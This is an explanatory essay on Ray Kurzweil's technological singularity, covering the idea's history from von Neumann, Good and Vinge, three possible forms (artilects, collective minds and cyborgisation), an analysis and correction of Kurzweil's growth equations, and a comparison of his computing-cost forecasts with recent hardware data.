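# Kurzweil's technological singularity and three forms it might take: artilects, collective minds and large-scale cyborgisation

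## What Kurzweil means by the singularity, and the three forms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period of very rapid technological progress, above all in machine intelligence. The idea owes most of its fame to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early text and speech recognition and later joined Google as a researcher. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it around 2045 and thinks people will go through it by merging with their machines.

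Several people used the word "singularity" before Kurzweil, not all in the same sense. Much of the disagreement over whether a singularity is coming is between people who use the word for different events.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Kurzweil traces the use of "singularity" for a break in human history to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before.

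Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress. The British statistician I. J. Good brought superhuman minds into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

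Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman machines, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the acceleration von Neumann noticed would yield only a glut of riches. He also quoted Good's condition about control in full, whereas the passage from Good that Kurzweil used to open a section in 2005 stops just before that condition.

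In his early essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The law is his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He expanded the essay into the 2005 book. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) describes the singularity chiefly as a merger, the point at which people join their brains to AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

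Companies that build AI now use the word too. In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a gradual change in which each wonder soon becomes routine. His account is closer to Kurzweil's steep but continuous curve than to Vinge's picture of all the old rules disappearing "in the blink of an eye".

### Infinity, a horizon, or a very steep curve

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. Kurzweil illustrates this with the function y = 1/x, in which y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. If x is the time remaining until some date, the formula gives infinite growth on that date.

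In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As the day arrived, Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's explanation that the choice of day was a joke (the 13th was von Foerster's birthday) and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold numbers down. When a fitted curve goes to infinity, the sensible conclusion is that it will stop fitting. Some writers on technology still keep the infinity in their definition. Hutter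 (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, describes a scenario in which self-accelerating advances bring "infinite progress in finite time".

Vinge, by contrast, meant a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted. The usual comparison is with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the strong version of this view with a chess example. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is. This argument doesn't depend on a growth rate, and a society could cross such a horizon slowly.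 The example also suggests a limit to the claim, since a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move may still predict that it will win.

Kurzweil's singularity is built on exponential growth, which means repeated multiplication by a constant, so the quantity that grows is finite on every date. He said so in 2001, 2005 and 2024, and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor. Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that an event built on exponential growth is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Kurzweil would agree. The growth only looks vertical, and only to people without enhancement. To explain why, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. In one year they would do a millennium of work, and some of that work would go into making themselves faster still.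 At a million times the speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. The singularity is also a partial horizon, which Kurzweil has found hard but not impossible to see past, and he expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

Yudkowsky separates accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil, from Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. These ideas support one another in their modest versions but conflict in their strong ones, so they are harder to combine than popular accounts suggest. For example, projecting the historical growth of computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099 assumes that prediction still works after that point, which Vinge denies. It also assumes that smarter designers will not push growth above the historical trend, which Good argues they will.

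Kurzweil does read off such values, predicting that by 2100 the machine part of human thought will exceed the capacity of the unaided brain by a factor of trillions of trillions. He also has a partial reply on the intelligence explosion, which he treats as part of the trend. He argues that humans alone would soon be too slow to sustain the acceleration, and that self-improving machines allow it to continue. Whether these machines would keep progress on the old curve is disputed, and the history of computing so far cannot settle the question, because humans designed or directed nearly all of that progress.

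### The six epochs and the two dates

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before to build the next. In the first four, information lies successively in the structure of atoms and molecules, DNA, the nervous systems of animals, and human technology. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when technology and human intelligence merge. In the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads outwards from Earth and reorganises matter for computation. In 2024, Kurzweil still placed humanity in the fourth epoch.

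Kurzweil expects the fifth epoch to be reached in 2029, a forecast he first made in 1999. By then, he says, an AI will pass a valid Turing test, meaning that a judge communicating with it by text will be unable to tell it from a person. This is his criterion for human-level AI. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, did not specify how to run it, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote their own, much harder rules for a bet on the outcome. Kurzweil notes that a machine able to pass the test would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to any mathematical problem would give it away. A machine that is human-level in his sense would therefore already be well beyond the best people in most fields.

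It is harder to say what 2045 marks. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, calls the matching of human intelligence "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so fast that unenhanced people can no longer follow. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* instead gives a billion as the factor by which humans will multiply their effective intelligence by merging with machines. In the 2024 book the corresponding figure is "many millions-fold".

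In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts finds the choice of 2045 puzzling. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear to the group why it should wait for a billionfold surplus, or why the developments Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption. The objection seems right, and it follows from Kurzweil's own account of growth. A smooth exponential has no special point, and the "knee" he sees in it moves whenever someone redraws the graph on another scale. So 2045 marks a fairly arbitrary level on a curve, unlike 2029, which marks something that a panel of judges could observe.

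### Why he expects a human civilisation

Unlike Vinge, who thought the human era would end, Kurzweil maintains that civilisation will remain human even when most of its intelligence runs on machines. He gives several reasons for this.

One link between humans and machine intelligence is descent. Machine intelligence comes out of human work, and Kurzweil expects much of it to come from studying how the brain operates and copying its methods. But descent alone doesn't show that humanity would survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil cites, called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", a description that would still fit if humans died out.

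Kurzweil also defines humans as the species that inherently seeks to extend its reach beyond its current limits, and he concludes that a civilisation that keeps doing so is still human. By this definition, almost any ambitious successor to humanity would count as human, including one with no people in it.

The merger of people and machines is central to Kurzweil's singularity. He pictures nonbiological intelligence growing inside people's own minds rather than in separate machines, through microscopic robots and links from the brain to remote computers, until it does most of their thinking. Biological capacity stays roughly fixed while the added part keeps doubling. If this happens, many of the superhuman minds of 2045 will be people who were alive in 2030. Whether the result is human in character therefore depends on a particular technology arriving in time and on most people accepting it.

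Kurzweil predicts that the new intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who decline enhancement, and that looking after these people will take up a trivial share of the intelligences' thought. Vinge had already rejected this idea, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil raises the worry in his own book, in an imagined conversation where a machine from 2048 promises a woman from 2004 respect and even reverence, and she replies that she will be its "revered pet".

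### Three forms the event might take

Vinge's essay listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis calls machines with mental capacities vastly above the human level artilects, short for artificial intellects. A collective mind is a set of people, machines or both so integrated that it perceives, decides and learns as one system. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calls his version the global brain, which consists of all people and computers linked through the internet. Goertzel, an AI researcher, likewise expects a global network of humans and AI programs, rather than a single machine, to reach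 superintelligence. In the magazine Mindplex, he explains that its title is his word for a mind more unified than human society but less unified than an individual.

Intimate interfaces lead to cyborgisation, the addition of technology to bodies and brains so that it becomes part of how a person thinks or acts. Cyborgisation is large-scale when most people adopt it. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans.

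Biological enhancement fits best beside cyborgisation, as a weaker way of improving existing people. *Life Before Earth* (2013) gives it a larger role, suggesting that genetic manipulation and growth factors during brain development might add neurons and connections, and so bring an "organic singularity" before the technological one. Hutter doubts that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a singularity, given the physical and biological limits. Kurzweil agrees, because better genes would still leave a brain made of the same slow material. Connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions a second, which by his figures is at least a million times fewer than electronics.

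The division of the singularity into artilects, collective minds and cyborgs combines several authors' ideas and separates cases by who or what does the thinking. Kurzweil does not divide it this way, and no other author seems to have proposed exactly this list. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, comes closest, listing questions that believers in a singularity ask about whether AIs will wipe us out, and whether people will upload their brains to a computer cloud or dissolve into an AI "hive-mind". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguishes only two scenarios, superintelligent machines and amplified humans, and blames much of the public confusion on mixing them up.

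| Form | Where the intelligence sits | Are humans part of it? | Main proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artilects | In machines | No | Hugo de Garis |
| Collective minds | In a network of people and computers | Yes, as members of a larger system | Francis Heylighen, after Vernor Vinge |
| Large-scale cyborgisation | In individual people, with most of the capacity in added hardware | Yes, as enhanced individuals | Ray Kurzweil |

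The three forms can overlap. Millions of people whose brains were permanently linked to the same remote computers would be cyborgs, and might also be on the way to forming a collective mind. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines in 2029 but links from brain to cloud only during the 2030s. On his timetable, machines at or above the human level would therefore exist for some years alongside people who had not yet merged with them.

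## The feedback loop in the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates by extrapolating a trend, and the law of accelerating returns is his explanation of why the trend should continue. His verbal account of the law describes two feedback loops, one of tools and one of money, and a way past the limits of any single technology. His equations include only part of the money loop, and they depend on how much old knowledge helps people find new knowledge, which he assumed rather than derived.

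### Tools and money

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) begins with how people use tools to make better tools, taking computing as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the machines. He sees the same pattern in biology, where DNA recorded designs that worked and evolution's later experiments built on them.

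Kurzweil describes the growth of "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. A simpler theory that explains more adds order, but doubling the size of a data file does not. The definition covers both animals and microchips, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure order across the two, so the numerical case for accelerating returns rests on narrower quantities such as the price of computing.

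In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure requires counting each decade at the rate reached by its end, whereas smooth compounding gives about 14,800 years. The greater difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress".

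In the money loop, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds its progress further. In computing, chips get better for the same price, and manufacturers also make many more of them. Kurzweil concludes that there is a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

### S-curves and the five paradigms of computing

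Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology runs out of room. He calls one technical approach to a problem a paradigm, and he expects its performance to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then an explosive phase, then a levelling off. The usual equation for such a curve is

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where X is performance, dX/dt is the speed at which X is rising, K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While X is small, K − X is almost equal to K and the growth is very nearly exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, and it fades to nothing as X approaches K.

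When a paradigm matures, research money moves to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to make computers cheaper, until the tubes could not get any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced vacuum tubes. The new paradigm then began its own S-curve. Kurzweil sees the long exponential as a cascade of such curves.

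His main example is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The earliest are electromechanical machines of the kind that counted the 1890 US census. Relay machines came next, then vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, then the transistor machines of the first space launches, and finally computers built from integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to this fifth paradigm. Kurzweil instead plots calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, so he can compare a chip with a relay. The choice is also reasonable because people who buy chips want speed and storage, and don't care about transistor counts (steve.blog, *the moores law update for 128 years*, 2024).

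In 2001 Kurzweil expected the shrinking of flat circuits to end no later than 2019 and named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm. He also answered the common objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits do when they fill a new habitat. He argued that a technological process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, both of which he regards as relatively unbounded. Matter and energy limit computation, but he did not expect them to constrain growth for a century or more.

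Four successful handovers are real evidence, but the pressure to find a successor explains why engineers look for one without explaining why a suitable one should exist. For a cascade of S-curves to add up to a steady exponential, each new ceiling has to be higher than the last by a similar factor, and each new paradigm has to arrive on time. Computing has been unusually lucky because a chip consists of vast numbers of identical parts, so engineers could double its capacity by making the parts smaller. No similar route exists for cars or houses. A cascade can also add up to something other than an exponential. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites work by Meyer and Vallée, who found S-curves inside the growth of many technologies but thought that the total was rising faster than exponentially and that regulation or a catastrophe would stop it.

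### The equations

In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil turns the argument into a few lines of calculus. V is the "velocity" of computation, meaning calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge about designing and building computers, and t is time. The symbols c₁, c₂ and so on are constants whose values he leaves open. He makes two assumptions:

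V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

According to the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. The second makes the speed at which knowledge grows, dW/dt, proportional to computing power. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that always grows by the same fraction of its size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. The doubling time never changes.

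Kurzweil thought that the doubling time of computing had changed, from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one at the end. To account for this he added N, the resources people devote to computation, and assumed that N grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the resources behind the machines. The solution is

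W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x, and W₀ is now only a scaling constant. An exponential sits inside another exponential, which is why Kurzweil calls the growth double exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but W is finite on every date.

An earlier version, in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, makes an error in the last step, where he arrives at a formula of the form (a^(bt))^(ct). This simplifies to a^(bct²), which is not double exponential because its relative growth rate increases only linearly. Sandberg makes the same error, writing the solution as exp(Ct²). The 2005 version is correct for these assumptions.

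A more serious problem is the treatment of N. Kurzweil says that computing attracts resources because it is getting more effective, so N ought to depend on W, but in his equation it depends only on time. Sandberg objects that this is unexplained, and that W would become infinite at a finite time if knowledge increased the resources. If N is proportional to W^b, with b above zero, then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+b), and any exponent above 1 makes W infinite in finite time. Hans Moravec had already tried a case of this kind in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, and added a steady contribution from human researchers. His solution was W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2. So if Kurzweil had included the feedback between effectiveness and resources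 in his equations as he describes it, he would have got the kind of singularity that he says he does not believe in.

### Three regimes of growth

The general case is easier to see with the constants removed:

dW/dt = W^a

Everything now depends on the exponent a. The table takes W = 1 at t = 0.

| Exponent | Solution | Time for each doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | W = (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times the one before | Growth never stops, but its percentage rate falls towards zero |
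| a = 1 | W = e^t | Always the same | Exponential growth |
| a = 2 | W = 1/(1 − t) | Half the one before | W is infinite at t = 1 |

With a = 2, knowledge doubles at t = 1/2, again at 3/4 and again at 7/8, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1. Lowering the exponent a delays the singularity. With these starting values, it comes at t = 1/(a − 1), which is 10 for a = 1.1 and 100 for a = 1.01. Moravec (2003) points out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

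In his appendix, Kurzweil works through the case where *a* is greater than 1. He rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks the data so far match a double exponential.

The appeal to finite resources is weaker than it seems, because it rules out endless exponential growth as well as curves that reach infinity. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains room only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outruns. A model with an infinity in it can still describe growth well for a long time. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, fitted the numbers closely until about 1970. One explanation Sandberg reviews, from the economist Michael Kremer, is that more people made more inventions and the inventions fed more people. This is a money loop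 with population in place of money.

The remaining reason, the data, is better, though a double exponential and a curve that reaches infinity far in the future can look similar over one century. Kurzweil's description of the data has also changed. In 2024 he called the trend since 1939 a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling about every sixteen months.

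### What the exponent measures

The exponent a measures how strongly past knowledge affects new discovery. At a = 1, having 1% more knowledge makes discovery 1% faster. Above 1, the gain is more than proportional. Between 0 and 1, past knowledge still helps, but less than proportionally. A negative exponent would mean that each discovery makes the next one harder.

There are good arguments for values both above and below 1. One argument for a higher value is that innovations often multiply one another's effects. A better type of circuit, a better wire layout and a better algorithm each speed up a computation by some factor, and a machine with all three is faster by the product of those factors. This is why *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* describes V = c₁W, in which knowledge only adds to computing power, as a conservative assumption.

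However, researchers tend to find the easy things first. If the number of useful facts about nature is limited, the remaining ones become harder to find as more are discovered. Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment in science, so exponentially growing budgets produce only a steady flow of them. Moravec adds that a new idea often makes an older one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and that searching a growing body of knowledge takes more and more computation.

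"Conservative" is a misleading word for Kurzweil's assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). If each unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor C, knowledge would grow as dW/dt = C^W, an equation that Kurzweil solves in the same appendix, and it too reaches infinity on a finite date. Moravec tried weaker versions, in which computing power grew much more slowly with knowledge, and found that the infinity persisted until V was proportional to W. An assumption slightly more generous than Kurzweil's would therefore bring the infinity back.

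The double exponential also disappears if the exponent a is slightly below 1. If resources still grow at the rate c₄, knowledge settles into ordinary exponential growth at the rate c₄/(1 − a). Its doubling time stops shrinking, and growth continues only as long as resources keep increasing. Kurzweil's result therefore needs an exponent of exactly 1, but he offers no measurement to support that value. Some economists who model growth choose the same value because they consider the alternatives implausible. Sandberg criticises them for this because a model can be right about the present without holding for all time.

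The exponent could also change along the way. Kurzweil's equations leave out human designers and have knowledge grow in proportion to computing power alone from the census machines onwards. But humans did nearly all the early design work, at a pace that barely changed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter takes up Yudkowsky's argument about what happens when AIs running on the computers become the designers. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series adds up to four years, which corresponds to the a = 2 row of the table. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, though he expects the laws of physics to rule out an actual infinity.

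### The network term

Kurzweil gives a second argument for the double exponential, which does not depend on N. It begins with the value of a network such as the internet. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the networking standard Ethernet, proposed that a network with n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high. He argues that if the internet doubles in size, its value to him rises but does not double, and he takes the logarithm of n as a reasonable estimate of the value to each user. The total value is then proportional to n log n. On this estimate, when a network grows from one million to two million users, its value per user rises by about 5% and its total value slightly more than doubles. Under Metcalfe's formula, the total would quadruple.

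*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* carries the logarithm over to knowledge, with W in the place of n:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The appendix gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is not quite right. The rate of change of exp(e^t) is e^t times exp(e^t). Since e^t is the logarithm of this W, that comes to W ln W, and the separate W in the equation is missing. The correct solution, starting from W = 1 at t = 0, is

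W = exp(e^t − 1)

Moravec gives it in this form. Since ln W is now e^t − 1, W + W ln W equals e^t times W, which is the rate of change of the new expression. The printed version is too large by a factor of e at every date, but the growth is double exponential in both versions.

The step from users to knowledge is much weaker than the algebra. Kurzweil gives no reason why a formula for how much a person gains from a larger internet should also describe how fast a civilisation makes discoveries. The result also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Moravec showed that if the logarithmic factor is squared, giving dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)², the solution becomes infinite at t = 1. Metcalfe's n², applied in the same way, would give dW/dt = W², whose solution also becomes infinite. Whether knowledge stays finite would then depend on a rough judgement about what the internet is worth to a user.

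### The fitted curve and its dates

Kurzweil does not calculate his dates from c₁, c₂ and the other constants. He fits a curve to the record of actual machines. His sources, which *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists, include online chronologies of computing, an article in the magazine BYTE and a 1961 history of the US Army's ordnance computers. The curve in the appendix, which also appears in the 2001 essay, is

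cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the power of 10 is 6.00 − 11.00, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. For 2000, it is 20.40 − 11.00, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The annual increase in the power of 10 also grows, becoming 3.4 times as large (20.40/6.00) over any hundred years.

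For 2023 the steps are as follows. The year is 123 years after 1900, and dividing by 100 gives 1.23. Raising 3.4 to the power 1.23 gives 4.505. Six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. The curve therefore gives 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. The same steps for other years give these values:

| Year | Power of 10 | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time on the curve |
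|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.00 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 9.40 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.03 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 17.04 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2049 | 26.16 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months |

Kurzweil puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second (cps), so $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, and one cent buys it around 2037. Ten billion brains come to 10^26 cps, which $1,000 buys around 2049. These dates agree with those in the appendix.

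Because the curve is so steep, the dates change little with the estimate of the brain's computing speed. The 2001 essay used 2 × 10^16 cps and arrived at the same years. The appendix also gives 10^19 cps for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, but this thousandfold increase moves the first date only from 2023 to about 2031. The dates also depend on what counts as a calculation. In 2001 Kurzweil explained that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He reckoned this difference shifted the dates by about six years. The formula has no jump at 2000, so it is unclear how much of this difference its dates already include.

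The curve has the same double exponential shape as the solution with N, and the two match if c₄ is about 0.0122. The resources devoted to computation would then have to grow by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. The appendix puts those resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, the world would have been spending nearly $300 billion a year on computation in 1905, when the industry made punched-card tabulators and mechanical calculators. Spending must have grown far faster than that, and in Kurzweil's equations this would make the curve bend upwards much more sharply than the performance of real machines did. Either extra money buys much less progress than the equations assume, or the exponent on knowledge is below 1.

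## The law and its forecasts against the record

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's 2005 curve, from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is easy to check because it gives a figure for every year. On this curve, $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of computing in 2023 and ten times as much in 2026.

Comparing this with real hardware requires deciding what counts as a calculation. AI chips do much of their arithmetic on short numbers, such as 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The research group Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number. By that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Dividing by eight gives the number of 8-bit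 operations, which are close to the simple neural-network calculations that Kurzweil had in mind.

Kurzweil's own numbers are similar. The last entry in the price-performance table in his 2024 book is a Google chip from 2023, the TPU v5e, which performs about 130 billion operations per second per dollar.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 2023 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 curve | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
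| Kurzweil's 2024 table, best machine | 1.3 × 10^14 | No entry |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip sold, 8-bit | 7 × 10^13 | 1.75 × 10^14 |
| Curve divided by average chip | About 150 | About 600 |

Hardware from early 2023 matched the curve's value for 2016, and hardware sold at the end of 2025 matched its value for 2017, so the lag grew from about seven years to about eight and a half.

No reasonable adjustment closes the gap. Inflation since 2005 accounts for a factor of less than two. Counting every bit-operation as a separate calculation still leaves a shortfall of about 80-fold in 2026. Other adjustments would widen the gap, since Epoch AI uses manufacturers' listed peak speeds and the price of the chip or module without the server.

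In the 2024 book, Kurzweil took 10^14 operations per second as the likely maximum for the brain, a hundredth of the figure he had used in 2005. By the lower figure, $1,000 bought enough computing to match a brain in 2023, as he had forecast. But the hardware was about a hundred times too slow to meet the 2005 figure, so the forecast comes true only because he lowered the target.

The growth rate matters more than the level because doubling times on the curve keep shrinking, to under eleven months by 2023. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has since grown by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* put the doubling time for machine-learning chips at 2.1 years. The slowdown seems to have begun before the AI boom. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that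 the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Progress comes in spurts. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Kurzweil's defenders can point to such spurts, but they average out over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was at its launch in 2016, whereas the 2005 curve rises about 770-fold between those years.

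If the 49% trend continues, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2036, rather than in 2023 as Kurzweil forecast. It will buy 10^26, his figure for the whole human race, in the 2090s rather than in 2049. The record therefore supports sustained exponential growth, but not the accelerating exponential from which he took his dates.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The world's total computing power has grown much faster than these figures suggest, mostly because companies have spent more. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in constant dollars, add up to about $3.8 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold each quarter grew about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

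In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Chips improved by 49% a year, so spending must have grown by about 68% a year. Growth of 2.5 times a year is a doubling every nine months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's 2005 curve at this date. This does not confirm his curve, because the curve describes how much computing power a fixed sum buys.

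Spending cannot grow at this rate for long. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. According to its *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, growth in computing power will slow towards the rate at which chips improve.

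Peak arithmetic speed may understate that improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips seem to suit this work better than their arithmetic speed suggests. A price-performance series based on useful work could therefore look better for Kurzweil than one based on operations, but nobody has such a series going back to 1900.

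### Whether discovery gets harder

Kurzweil's equations require the exponent on past knowledge to be exactly 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) provide figures that can be used to estimate it. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

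The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971, in line with Moore's law. But keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

Suppose that progress follows

dW/dt = N × W^a

where W now stands for transistors per chip and N for the number of researchers. The growth rate of W is then N × W^(a − 1). It stayed constant while N rose by 6.8% a year and W by 35%, so 1 − a must be about 6.8/35, or 0.2, which makes a about 0.8. This is close to Kurzweil's value but on the wrong side of it. With an exponent of 0.8, Moore's law would have slowed if the industry had stopped hiring.

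Chips are a favourable case compared with the wider economy. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The same calculation for the whole economy gives an exponent of about −2, which means that past discoveries make new ones harder.

These estimates come from a period when people did the research. If AI takes over part of the work, research effort will depend on past progress. For chips, the combined exponent would pass 1 if each 1% of progress raised research effort by more than 0.2%. The historical figures therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion, though they count against the claim that accelerating returns have operated throughout the past.

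In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves suggested that discovery gets harder because of a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they go into a natural system. They thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of how the mind works, which faster computers would not provide, and they saw no sign that neuroscience was progressing exponentially. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

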